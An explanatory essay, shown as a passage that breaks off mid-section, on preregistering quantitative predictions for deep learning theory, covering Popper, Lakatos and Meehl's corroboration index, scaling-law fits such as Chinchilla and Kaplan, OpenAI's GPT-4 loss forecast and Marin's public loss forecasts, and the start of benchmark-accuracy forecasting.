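# Preregistered quantitative predictions as a standard for deep learning theory relevant to safety

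## What a risky prediction is and what preregistration adds

Deep learning theory is the study of why neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, learn what they learn. It ranges from proofs about idealised networks to formulas that engineers fit to measurements of real ones. Preregistration means recording a prediction and the rule for judging it, with a date that others can check, before the data exist or before anyone involved has seen them. It is common in psychology and clinical trials but rare in deep learning.

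Some arguments about AI safety depend on theories of deep learning. A developer may use a formula fitted to smaller models to argue that its next model will lack some dangerous ability. Or it may argue that a method for reading a network's internal states will still work in a network ten times larger. Nobody can test such a claim directly when it matters, because nobody has trained the network yet. But people can check the record of the theory behind it to see whether its proponents ever predicted a result that could have gone the other way, or only explained results they already knew.

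Some researchers in the field now ask for this. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, want a theory that makes unambiguous quantitative statements that experiments can check, and they list rigorous foundations for AI safety work among the theory's intended uses. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, make a similar demand of interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal workings. They want its claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive before anyone uses them to evaluate a model, and they think many current claims don't meet that standard.

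### The vocabulary of training

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Training sets these values. Simon and colleagues list what goes into a training run: an architecture (the form of the function), data, an objective, and a learning rule with its starting values and settings. For a language model, the data are text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the objective is to predict the next token. The loss measures how badly the model does this. At each step, the training program calculates which way to move each parameter to reduce the loss, then moves it slightly.

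A loss of 2.25, on the usual natural-log scale, means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about one in ten, and a loss of 3.0 means about one in twenty. Compute is the amount of arithmetic that training takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training a standard language model takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, so training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

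Researchers can record every weight and loss value during training, and they can rerun the experiment. The obstacle, according to Simon and colleagues, is complexity rather than opacity, so deep learning theorists have less excuse for vagueness than psychologists do.

### Four things called prediction

Suppose a laboratory trains its largest model so far and the loss is 2.25. Four people could say they predicted it. The first derived the number from theory, calculating 2.25 from premises about the data and the learning rule without using the measured losses of other models. The second made an extrapolated fit by drawing a curve through the losses of smaller models and extending it. The third forecast only the direction of the effect, saying that the loss would be lower than last time. The fourth made a postdiction, showing after the run that her theory, properly understood, gives 2.25.

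These claims deserve different amounts of credit. A correct derived number supports the premises used to derive it, while a correct extrapolated fit supports only the claim that a regularity continues, whatever its cause. In *Science as Successful Prediction* (Lakatos, 1970), the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos gives such extrapolation very little credit, remarking that someone who knows swan A is white makes no progress by announcing that all swans are white, since this leads only to more white swans. That seems too harsh for safety work, where the user often wants a dependable forecast more than an explanation. But a fitted curve doesn't show where it will stop holding, and safety arguments usually depend on it beyond the range anyone has measured.

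Predicting only the direction of an effect is less risky than it looks. In *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967), the psychologist Paul Meehl argued that better measurement makes a numerical prediction harder to pass, because it reveals smaller discrepancies, but makes a directional prediction easier to pass. Almost any two groups differ a little, so a precise study will find a difference, and the theorist has about an even chance of having guessed its direction. In *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990), Meehl cited a personality questionnaire given to thousands of people, in which men and women differed significantly on all but 43 of the 550 items. Something similar probably holds for neural networks. Almost any change to a training recipe will raise or lower the loss, so a correct guess about the direction is weak support for the reasoning behind it.

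A prediction more specific than the direction of an effect can be useful even if it doesn't give a number. Meehl (1990) argued in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* that a theory too weak to predict a value may still predict the shape of a curve, or imply that two separately computed quantities are equal.

### Risk, novelty and severity

The idea that a prediction should be risky comes from Karl Popper. In *Science*, Popper (1957) recalled comparing Einstein's theory of gravitation with Freud's and Adler's psychologies in Vienna in 1919. An Adlerian could use feelings of inferiority to explain both a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who dies trying to save the child. Einstein's theory implied that starlight bends as it passes the sun, and Arthur Eddington's eclipse expedition of 1919 could have found that it does not.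 Popper concluded that a confirmation should count only if, without the theory, we would have expected an outcome incompatible with the theory.

Popper concedes in a footnote that about half of the effect follows from classical physics, if one treats light as a stream of projectiles. For a ray that grazes the sun, Einstein predicted a deflection of about 1.75 arcseconds, while the classical calculation gives about 0.87. Both theories predict bending in the same direction, so a test had to measure the amount of bending to distinguish them.

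A failed prediction rarely refutes a theory as neatly as this example suggests. Meehl pointed out that a theory implies an observation only when combined with auxiliary assumptions about the instruments and the subject matter, a clause saying that other things are equal, and a statement of the experimental conditions. A miss shows that the theory or at least one of these other premises is false, but not which. Someone who forecast a loss of 2.25 and sees 2.60 can blame the learning rate, a change in the mix of training text or a hardware fault, and any of these might be the true explanation. Popper objected to ad hoc explanations, which save a theory from refutation but damage its scientific standing.

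Lakatos's account is more forgiving and closer to how scientists behave. He held that no experiment refutes a theory until a better theory is available, and that we should judge a series of theories, each amended to cope with the failures of the last. The series is progressive if each amendment predicts some new and unexpected fact and some of these predictions turn out to be true. Otherwise it is degenerating. Researchers protect a "hard core" of central claims by attributing failures to the auxiliary assumptions around it, the "protective belt". Meehl added that this is reasonable only if the theory has a record of successes that would have been strange coincidences had it been false. *Appraising and Amending Theories* illustrates this with a theory of the weather. Correctly forecasting rain at some time in April impresses nobody. Correctly naming the five days on which it will rain is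 better, and also giving the correct amount for each day justifies a good deal of patience when the theory later goes wrong.

Neither man required a prediction to come before the observation. Lakatos says in a footnote that his use of "prediction" includes postdiction, and he counts a fact as novel if earlier knowledge made it improbable. Mercury's orbit makes a good case for this view. Astronomers had known for half a century that the orbit drifts faster than Newton's theory allows when Einstein derived the missing 43 arcseconds per century in 1915. Physicists rightly took the result as strong evidence for his theory, since there was nothing in his equations he could adjust to fit the known figure.

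Theorists of deep learning usually have plenty to adjust: which networks to train, for how long, which quantity to plot, which runs to leave out as failures. Here the work of the philosopher Deborah Mayo helps. On her account a claim has passed a severe test if the data agree with it and if the procedure would very probably have produced worse agreement had the claim been false. The "procedure" includes everything the researcher would have done had the data looked different. Suppose that a theory is false and that each of twenty independent analyses has a 5 per cent chance of agreeing with it anyway. The chance that at least one agrees is 64 per cent. A reader who sees only the analysis that worked cannot tell whether it was the only one or the best of twenty, and the evidence is much weaker in the second case. A dated record of the intended analysis lets the reader tell. (Mayo's criterion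 also works in the other direction: if a test had little chance of detecting an effect, its failure to do so is poor evidence that the effect is absent.)

### Meehl's corroboration index

Meehl tried to put a number on how much a success, or a near miss, should count for a theory. The formula, which Meehl gives in *Cliometric Metatheory* (1992), is

C = (1 − I/S) × (1 − D/S)

S is the range of outcomes that background knowledge allowed beforehand. I is the tolerance, the width of the interval that counts as a success. D is the miss, the distance from the observed value to the nearest edge of that interval, or zero if the value falls inside. Nalborczyk, in *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*, explains the two factors as the theory's intolerance and its closeness to the data.

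Suppose a laboratory's last model had a loss of 2.5, and informed people think the next one could land anywhere from 2.0 to 3.0, since a large run can go wrong. One theorist forecasts a loss of 2.25 ± 0.01, and another forecasts only that the loss will fall. The first forecast has a tolerance of 0.02. The second has a tolerance of 0.5, because it allows any loss from 2.0 up to 2.5.

| Range thought possible beforehand | "2.25 ± 0.01", result 2.25 | "2.25 ± 0.01", result 2.27 | "The loss will fall", either result |
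|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 to 3.00 (S = 1.00) | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 2.20 to 2.30 (S = 0.10) | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 2.23 to 2.27 (S = 0.04) | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0 |

In the top row, the exact forecast scores nearly twice as much as the vague one, even when the exact forecast is wrong and the vague one is right. Meehl intended this because he thought working scientists already gave more credit to a theory that predicted a narrow interval and just missed it than to one that could hardly fail.

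In the lower rows, someone has already fitted a simple trend line to the losses of smaller models. Meehl counts previous research as background knowledge, so if the trend line puts the next loss between 2.23 and 2.27, S should be that interval. The same forecast with the same result now scores 0.50 instead of 0.98. The prediction "the loss will fall" scores zero, because the trend line had already ruled out any other outcome. If the trend line were accurate to ± 0.01, the exact forecast would also score zero.

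So the choice of S largely determines the score, and a theorist can make her forecast look impressive by comparing it with total ignorance. The preregistration should record the range and the simple method that produced it, along with the forecast. Meehl called the index crude. It treats every value inside S as equally plausible and gives a theorist no way to state how confident she is. He also proposed averaging C over many tests to get a theory's track record, which works only if the average includes the failures.

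### The same idea as a likelihood ratio

In Bayesian statistics, the likelihood ratio determines how much a result should change confidence in a theory. It is the probability of the observed result if the theory is true, divided by its probability if the theory is false. Multiplying the odds given to the theory beforehand by this ratio gives the odds it should have afterwards. Meehl's notion of theoretical risk concerns the denominator, since he asks that the observation be improbable without the theory.

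Suppose the theory gives a 90 per cent chance of a loss between 2.24 and 2.26. If the alternative is that any value from 2.0 to 3.0 is equally likely, it gives that interval a 2 per cent chance, and a success multiplies the odds of the theory against the alternative by 45. If the alternative is a trend line that spreads its probability evenly from 2.20 to 2.30, the chance is 20 per cent and the multiplier drops to 4.5. A miss divides the odds by about ten in the first case and by eight in the second. Once a decent trend line exists, a success is therefore much weaker evidence for the theory, but a failure is nearly as strong evidence against it as before. Near misses get no automatic credit, so the theorist has to say in advance how probable they are.

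Doubt about auxiliary assumptions weakens the evidence from a miss more than the evidence from a success. Suppose the theorist who predicted the wide range is only 70 per cent sure that her auxiliary assumptions hold, and that the loss could be anywhere if they fail. A success still multiplies the odds on her theory by about 32, roughly a third less than if she were sure of the assumptions. But a miss now divides the odds by less than three, which removes most of the penalty for failure. This may be part of the reason why theories survive so many bad results. One remedy is a validity gate, a check that the theorist fixes in advance and that the measurement must pass before it counts for or against the prediction. For a training run, the check might be that the learning rate was within a stated distance of the best one. If the run passes, the theorist can no longer blame a miss on the learning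 rate.

### What each kind of record rules out

All of this requires outsiders to know what the theorist predicted, and when. AI conferences and journals do not generally require preregistration, as Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) note in *Reproducibility*, although the machine learning conference NeurIPS hosted workshops on it in 2020 and 2021. Researchers can still commit to a prediction in several ways, some much more binding than others.

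A private note is the weakest form of preregistration. It keeps the researcher from misremembering what she expected, but it can't prove to outsiders that she made the prediction in advance, because she could have written the note after seeing the results.

A timestamp is better, provided that someone other than the author sets it. Version control systems, which programmers use to store files, attach a date to every saved change, or commit, but that date comes from the author's own computer and she can set it to anything. The commit becomes evidence once an outside server has logged when it arrived. A hash, a short string that a standard program computes from a file, can provide the same evidence without revealing the text. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different hash, so someone who publishes the hash now and the file next year proves that the file existed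 now. This prevents her from rewriting the forecast after the result, but she could still publish hashes of ten different forecasts and later reveal only the one that came true.

When an author posts forecasts publicly, readers can see all of them and object to vague wording while there is still time to fix it. But the author can still edit the post or take it down. A third-party registry, such as the one run by the Open Science Framework, keeps a frozen, dated copy, and a withdrawn entry leaves a trace. If a registry allows entries to stay private for a time, an author can register ten forecasts and, until they become public, mention only the one that came true.

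The registered report is the strictest form of preregistration. A journal sends the question, method and planned analysis to referees before the researchers collect any data, and if the plan is good, the journal commits to publishing the result whatever it is. The researchers then have much less reason to hide a failure, and someone other than the theorist has checked whether the tolerance is narrow enough for the test to be worth running.

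Preregistering a forecast, however strictly, does not make it risky. "The loss will fall" is as empty in a registered report as in an informal note. The record must also name in advance a falsifier, an outcome that would count against the theory. Without one, preregistration only postpones the argument about what the result means.

These records also don't show by themselves that the researcher hadn't already done the experiment. A medical trial would be hard to rehearse in secret, but a small deep learning experiment may take an hour on one machine, so a theorist can run it before registering her prediction of the result. A training run that costs millions of dollars is much harder to rehearse, but engineers can see the loss from the first hour, so if they file a forecast of the final value halfway through, they have already seen most of the curve.

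## Forecasting the loss of large training runs

The final loss of a large training run is probably the number that deep learning researchers forecast most often. A developer can train hundreds of small models but only one very large one, so she uses a forecast to choose the large model's size and amount of training text beforehand. She can also compare the run with the forecast while it is under way. To make the forecast, she uses a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates the loss to model size, data or compute. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes the main use of such formulas as deciding how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more data.

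### The formula, with one extrapolation

The best-known version comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), a team at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of training, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text. People usually interpret it as the unpredictability of language itself, since several words can reasonably follow most phrases. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having a limited amount of text. The exponents α and β determine how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow. If α is 0.35, a tenfold increase in parameters divides A/N^α by about 2.2.

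Researchers can't measure the five constants directly, so they train many small models, record N, D and L for each, and use a program to find the constants that give the smallest overall error. Suppose a laboratory has done this with models that took between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train, and wants to predict the loss at 10²³ FLOP. The table uses the constants from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) and assumes 20 tokens per parameter for every model.

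| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | E | A/N^α | B/D^β | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹⁸ | 158 million | 3.2 billion | 1.82 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 3.19 |
| 3 × 10²⁰ | 1.6 billion | 32 billion | 1.82 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 2.42 |
| 1 × 10²³ | 29 billion | 577 billion | 1.82 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.03 |

The parameters and the tokens each grow about 18-fold between the last two rows. This divides the parameter term by 2.7 and the data term by 2.9, does not change the floor, and lowers the loss from 2.42 to 2.03. The extrapolation factor, which is the compute of the forecast run divided by that of the largest run in the fit, is 333.

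About nine tenths of that final loss is a floor that further training cannot remove, so errors quoted as a percentage of the total loss look smaller than they are. An error of 1 per cent is 0.02, which is more than 9 per cent of the part that further training could remove. With the same constants, a laboratory at this scale would need about 1.7 times as much compute to lower its loss by 1 per cent, and about 11 per cent more compute to lower it by 0.2 per cent.

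The formula is a fitted regularity, so if the large run does finish at 2.03, the result supports only the claim that the regularity continues over another factor of 333 in compute, and no particular theory of why it holds. (Some theorists try to derive the exponents from properties of the data, which would be a different kind of success.)

The formula also fails outside a certain range. As the amount of training text approaches zero, the predicted loss goes to infinity, but an untrained model that gives equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8. Adding parameters always lowers the predicted loss, but a large model that trains on a small text many times will memorise it and get worse at predicting other text. Researchers therefore mostly apply the formula to runs in which the model sees each piece of text about once.

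### Kaplan's rule and the Chinchilla test

An earlier scaling law misled developers for about two years. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), most of them at OpenAI, reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the best amount of training text as compute to the power 0.27. Under this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger but train it on only 1.9 times as much text.

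Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and estimated the same exponents by three methods. They got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for model size and 0.50, 0.51 and 0.54 for text. With ten times the compute, the model and the amount of text should therefore each be roughly three times larger. With a thousand times the compute, the rule with an exponent of 0.73 gives a model 155 times larger, and the rule with an exponent of 0.50 gives one 32 times larger.

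DeepMind could readily test this because it had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann's three methods put the best size for Gopher's compute between 40 and 70 billion parameters. Kaplan's rule, extended to the same compute, gives several hundred billion, which would make Gopher too small, if anything. DeepMind then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large collection of text from varied sources. It also scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0 per cent.

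This was only a prediction about which of two models would do better, the kind that Meehl thought too easy to get right. His objection is weaker here because the accepted rule implied the opposite result, so a false theory would not have had an even chance of being right. DeepMind had also changed the optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights) and slightly changed the mix of text and the tokeniser, which may also have affected the result. The team published the prediction and the result together, so outsiders have only its word that the prediction came first.

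### The refit of 2024

Chinchilla's success made the formula famous, and many people used its published constants. Two years later Besiroglu and colleagues, at the research institute Epoch AI, tried to reproduce them. DeepMind had not released its data, so they recovered the model sizes, compute and losses of about 240 runs from the positions of the dots in one of the paper's charts and refitted the formula.

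| | E | A | B | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406 | 411 | 0.339 | 0.285 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482 | 2,085 | 0.348 | 0.366 |

The original constants fitted the recovered data poorly and disagreed with the paper's other two methods. They had also produced the lowest recommendation for Gopher's compute, 40 billion parameters. With the refitted constants, the best model for that compute has about 72 billion parameters and is trained on about 1.3 trillion tokens, which almost exactly matches Chinchilla. The refit therefore supports DeepMind's practical advice despite the errors in its published formula.

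Besiroglu and colleagues also noticed that the reported uncertainty was far too small. Hoffmann's third method put the exponent for model size between 0.454 and 0.455. They calculated that DeepMind would have needed more than 600,000 training runs to get an interval that narrow, and it probably had fewer than 500.

The cause was that the program searching for the constants had stopped before it reached the best fit. Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made the quantity being minimised so small that the program's stopping rule took effect early. The team accepted the criticism, and Borgeaud confirmed publicly that the search had ended too soon.

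The two sets of constants give almost the same loss for some moderately sized models and diverge only when extrapolated. For the 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP model in the worked example, the original constants give a loss of 2.420 and the refitted ones 2.423. At 10²³ FLOP they give 1.99 and 2.03, a gap of 2 per cent. Rounding the exponents to two decimals, as DeepMind printed them, also shifts the original formula's loss at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP by almost 2 per cent. Anyone who had registered a forecast with the original constants could have missed badly because a fitting program stopped too early, and might have spent months looking for the fault in the model.

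The estimate of the floor is especially doubtful because no one has trained a model anywhere near large enough to observe it. *on ai scaling*, an explanatory post on the forum LessWrong, gives 1.82 as the best loss anyone can reach, even with infinite compute, parameters and data. That value follows from the formula, but the original fit, to largely the same runs, put the floor at 1.69.

### Why Kaplan's exponent was too high

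Hoffmann's team attributed the disagreement with Kaplan partly to the learning rate schedule. The learning rate sets the size of each update to the weights and normally falls towards the end of a run. Kaplan's team used one schedule for runs of different lengths, so when they read off the loss partway through, the learning rate was still high and the loss was worse than a short run with a schedule matched to its length would have achieved. They would therefore have underestimated how well a model can do with less text, which would have contributed to their conclusion that model size should grow faster than the amount of text.

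Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced Kaplan's rule on two datasets, then changed Kaplan's procedure one step at a time until the exponent was close to Hoffmann's. The changes that mattered were counting the compute used by the network's last layer, shortening the warm-up period in which the learning rate rises from zero, and tuning the optimiser separately for each model size. They did not need the careful learning-rate decay that Hoffmann had thought essential.

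*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes most of the discrepancy to how Kaplan counted parameters. Kaplan left out the embedding, which stores a row of numbers for every token in a language model's vocabulary. In a small network with 8 layers and a width of 512, the embedding holds about 26 million parameters and everything else about 25 million, so leaving it out halves the count. In a network with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, it is only about 5 per cent of the total. The omission therefore shrinks the count much more for small models than for large ones, which makes model size seem to grow faster with compute than it does. Pearce and Song checked this by using the Chinchilla formula to simulate a study of only small models that counted parameters as Kaplan did, and they obtained an exponent close to Kaplan's.

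All of these accounts are postdictions. Porian's is the most convincing because the team reran the training, and the corrections could have failed to close the gap. It overlaps with Pearce and Song's, since both trace part of the error to how Kaplan treated the vocabulary layers of small models. Kaplan's power laws fitted his own measurements well, over models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. The problems in how his team had counted the small models' parameters and trained those models could not be detected from the quality of the fit.

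Readers of most scaling papers could not check for such faults. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed more than 50 of these papers in *(Mis)Fitting*. Forty-five fitted a power law, and most of those left out details needed to reproduce the result. The details concern which formula the researchers fitted, how they trained the models and counted their size, which runs and which points within a run they used, and how they ran the fitting program. When Li and colleagues varied such choices, the conclusions changed, including the best ratio of tokens to parameters. They offer a checklist for future papers. Researchers registering a forecast have an extra reason to complete it, because they could otherwise make the unspecified choices after seeing the result.

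### GPT-4's loss

The most famous loss forecast is OpenAI's for GPT-4, described in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. It fitted a simpler formula, L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is compute, b is negative and c is the floor. The formula doesn't need N and D separately if the developer always divides compute between them by the same rule. OpenAI fitted it to models trained in the same way as GPT-4 with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute, an extrapolation factor of 10,000. OpenAI reports that it made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using the run's partial results, and that the final loss agreed closely with the fitted curve.

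If this account is accurate, the forecast was impressive. A small error in the exponent or the floor can grow large when extrapolated over a factor of 10,000, and a bug in the training code could easily have made the forecast wrong.

But outsiders can check almost none of it. OpenAI published the forecast in March 2023, after GPT-4 had finished training, so it was not a public preregistration. The forecast appears as a dotted line on a chart, with the final loss on the line, but OpenAI did not give the predicted number or the fitted constants. The chart shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, and OpenAI did not disclose the model's size or the amount of training text. It measured the loss on a body of code that nobody else has. Readers also cannot tell whether OpenAI made similar forecasts for other runs and was wrong. The same report describes a forecast of GPT-4's coding ability, which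 is harder to predict than loss.

### Marin's public forecasts

Marin, a project to train language models entirely in the open, now publishes such forecasts. David Hall and Percy Liang started it at Stanford in 2024, and the non-profit Open Athena now employs its full-time engineers. For big runs, the team posts a predicted loss before launch and streams the training measurements live, which makes it hard to hide a run that goes badly. It keeps a public GitHub thread for each run, so an outside server records the time of each comment. The thread for the 129-billion-parameter run described below is issue 4697.

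Marin's first widely noticed success was Delphi, a family of models that Will Held and the Marin community described in *Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit* (2026). According to Marin's model card, the family's compute budgets range from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. At each of the lower budgets, the team trained models of several sizes, some deliberately far from the best size. One model with 6.7 billion parameters was trained on only 7 billion tokens, about one per parameter. By the refitted Chinchilla constants, its loss should be around 4 per cent higher than with the best use of the same compute. Comparing models within a budget shows which size is best, and the scaling law then describes how the best models change from one budget to the next.

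The team held back its models at 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP for testing, and trained held-back models with more than one random seed, which helps to show how much the loss varies by chance. The largest run had 24.96 billion parameters and 628 billion tokens, according to Marin's model card. The preregistered forecast, fitted to runs with about 300 times less compute, came within 0.2 per cent of that run's final loss. The extrapolation factor is much smaller than GPT-4's, but outsiders can download the models and the data behind the charts and redo the fit.

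In spring 2026 Marin trained a different type of network, a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many alternative blocks of parameters and uses only a few of them for each token. The model had 129 billion parameters, with 16 billion active for any one token, and Marin trained it on a trillion tokens with about 10²³ FLOP. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the team registered a predicted loss of 2.252 and that the actual loss was lower. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) says the loss was within 1 per cent of the prediction. The final loss was therefore between about 2.23 and 2.25.

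*Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that a third model, Snowball, which has 67 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active, also finished within 1 per cent of its target after 10 trillion tokens. Snowball's training text contained more code, which is easier to predict than prose, so its loss is not directly comparable with that of the 129-billion-parameter model.

These three forecasts all came close, but an earlier Marin run shows how one could fail. Hall recalls that the team started training a 32-billion-parameter model with guessed settings, and that its loss began to spike. No curve fitted to small, stable models would have predicted the spikes, and the engineers had to change the architecture partway through to rescue the run.

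Dial, who led the design of Marin's later training recipe, writes that preregistration only means something if the team puts effort into the forecast and picks an architecture that it trusts to scale predictably. In the month before the next launch, he tried to prevent such surprises by looking for faults that nobody had thought of. One was a numerical error that made the size of the output layer's weights collapse about once in 10,000 steps, in roughly one run in ten. Another was that modest increases in the embedding's learning rate caused much larger spikes in its gradient (the signal that drives its updates). The largest spike was about 6 times the typical value at the planned rate, 60 times with the rate 20% above plan, and 700 times with it 40% above plan. The learning rate itself came from a second fitted formula, based on the number of tokens, the width of the network and the batch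 size.

Each of these is an auxiliary assumption behind the loss forecast. When the forecast succeeds, much of the credit belongs to the engineers who made the run well-behaved enough for the regularity to hold, and their work is useful to anyone who wants dependable forecasts. Marin's record is therefore evidence about Marin's recipes and may not carry over to a developer who is less careful.

### When the loss comes in below the forecast

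Hall and Liang describe the result of the 129-billion-parameter run differently. Its final loss of 2.23 was slightly lower than forecast, which is a small error if the forecast was a prediction but better than required if it was a target. Engineers naturally treat it as a target, because a lower loss means a better model for the same money.

A loss below the forecast is worse for a safety argument than a loss above it. A developer may argue that a model will lack some dangerous ability because its predicted loss is too high, and a lower actual loss undermines that argument. Even a gap of 1 per cent isn't negligible. By the refitted formula, Chinchilla's loss should be only 1.3 per cent lower than Gopher's, but Chinchilla scored more than seven percentage points higher on the MMLU exam.

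The danger is greatest when a developer changes its recipe. Hall credits the 129-billion-parameter run with a 6.7-fold theoretical speedup over the Delphi recipe, meaning that the Delphi recipe would need about 6.7 times the compute to reach the same loss. Under the refitted Chinchilla constants, a speedup of that size at 10²³ FLOP lowers the loss by about 3 per cent. A forecast of the new model's loss from Delphi's curve would therefore have been too high, by much more than Marin's published errors.

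In August 2026 the Marin team began its largest run, training a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, on 18 trillion tokens, or about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) reports that the team publicly predicted the model's score on Paloma, a benchmark that measures how well a model predicts text from many sources. The team based the forecast on runs 300 times smaller. Open Athena calls it a lower bound on performance because the team planned to keep improving the model during training. About two weeks in, Hall reported that the run was following the predictions. The run finished on 5 November.

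Calling the forecast a lower bound makes it a prediction of direction only, because any better score then counts as a success. The changes made during the run also make the result a weaker test of the forecast. According to Dial, these included an updated mix of training text, a second phase with another mix, and two increases in the length of text the model handles at once. If the final score is better than predicted, the fitted law may have been too pessimistic or the new text may have helped, and nobody could tell which from the score alone. Marin could have reduced this problem by registering the planned changes and their expected effects along with the forecast.

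### Meehl's index and a plain power law

How much credit these forecasts deserve depends on what a simpler method would have predicted. The simplest is a power law with two constants and no floor, which is a straight line when loss and compute are both plotted on logarithmic scales. In the worked example, the small models have losses of 3.19, 2.73 and 2.42 at 3 × 10¹⁸, 3 × 10¹⁹ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The best straight line through these points falls by about 13 per cent for every tenfold increase in compute. Extended to 10²³ FLOP, it predicts a loss of 1.70, which is 16 per cent below the full formula's 2.03 and also below that formula's floor.

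*Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a set of interactive charts about a later stage of training on mathematics, reports the same bias. It fits models from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and holds back those at 10²¹ and 10²² as a check, and it notes that the version without a floor predicts too low a loss at very large compute. Readers can also remove the larger models from the fit and watch the predictions get worse. (The charts cover an easier task as well, predicting the end of a run from its own early part. An outsider should never confuse such a forecast with one made before launch.)

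Meehl's index compares a forecast's tolerance with S, the range that background knowledge allowed. A forecaster who had only the plain power law, and assumed the large model would do no worse than the best small one, could have expected any loss from 1.70 to 2.42. A fitted curve with a floor would have made that range much narrower. The table gives the index for three forecasts in the worked example, assuming each succeeds.

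| What background knowledge allowed | "2.03 ± 0.2%" | "2.03 ± 1%" | "2.03 or lower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain power law up to no improvement: 1.70 to 2.42 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Curve with a floor, good to ± 2% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Curve with a floor, good to ± 1% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.50 |

The ± 0.2 per cent column corresponds roughly to Delphi and the ± 1 per cent column to the 129-billion-parameter run. Both columns use the error reported afterwards as if it were a tolerance set beforehand, which makes the forecasts look better than they were. Both forecasts score very well against the plain power law, but forecasters have used curves with a floor for years, so the lower rows are the fairer comparison. In those rows, the forecast for the 129-billion-parameter run scores half or zero. The 2 per cent gap between the two sets of Chinchilla constants suggests that an ordinary published fit,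 extrapolated this far, is not reliable to 1 per cent. If so, a score of 0.90 is about right for Delphi.

The last column is for a forecast offered as a bound. Such a forecast scores about 0.5 however good the underlying curve is, because it excludes only the outcomes on one side. The plain power law's own forecast of 1.70, which is wrong by 16 per cent, would also score about 0.54 in the top row, so the index is a rough guide at best. Still, it shows how much lower a forecast can score when it is offered as a bound. To earn the higher scores, Marin would have to name a tolerance in advance and count a loss well below the forecast as a miss.

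## Forecasting benchmark scores and abilities

Most AI safety policies set their limits by what a model can do, such as helping someone make a weapon or breaking into computer networks. A developer who knows that its next model will have a loss of 2.03 still has to work out what that model can do. Researchers usually approach this through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark score is only a stand-in for a dangerous ability, but people can forecast it and check the forecast.

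### Two steps from compute to accuracy

Accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right, is hard to extrapolate. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model can score 25 per cent by guessing. Small models often stay near that level while their compute grows a hundredfold, and then larger ones improve quickly. A line fitted to the small models' scores would not predict that improvement.

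Many forecasters therefore work in two steps. They first pick a score that improves smoothly even while accuracy stands still, usually the log-probability that the model gives to the right answer. If a model raises the probability of the right answer from 20 to 30 per cent but still prefers a wrong one, its accuracy doesn't change but its log-probability does. The forecasters extrapolate this score to the compute of the planned model, much as they would extrapolate loss. Then they convert the result to accuracy with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. For a four-option test the curve might be

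accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(s(x − m)))

Here x is the average negative log-probability of the right answer, so lower is better. The midpoint m is the value of x at which accuracy is halfway between guessing and perfect, and s sets the steepness.

Suppose a laboratory has trained three small models, using up to 10²¹ FLOP each, and found that x fell by about 14 per cent for each tenfold increase in compute. The table extends that trend and converts the resulting values of x with two different sigmoids.

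| Compute (FLOP) | x | Accuracy if s = 12, m = 0.90 | Accuracy if s = 10, m = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.60 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 10²⁰ | 1.38 | 25.2% | 25.4% |
| 10²¹ | 1.19 | 27.2% | 27.4% |
| 10²² (forecast) | 1.03 | 38.5% | 36.0% |
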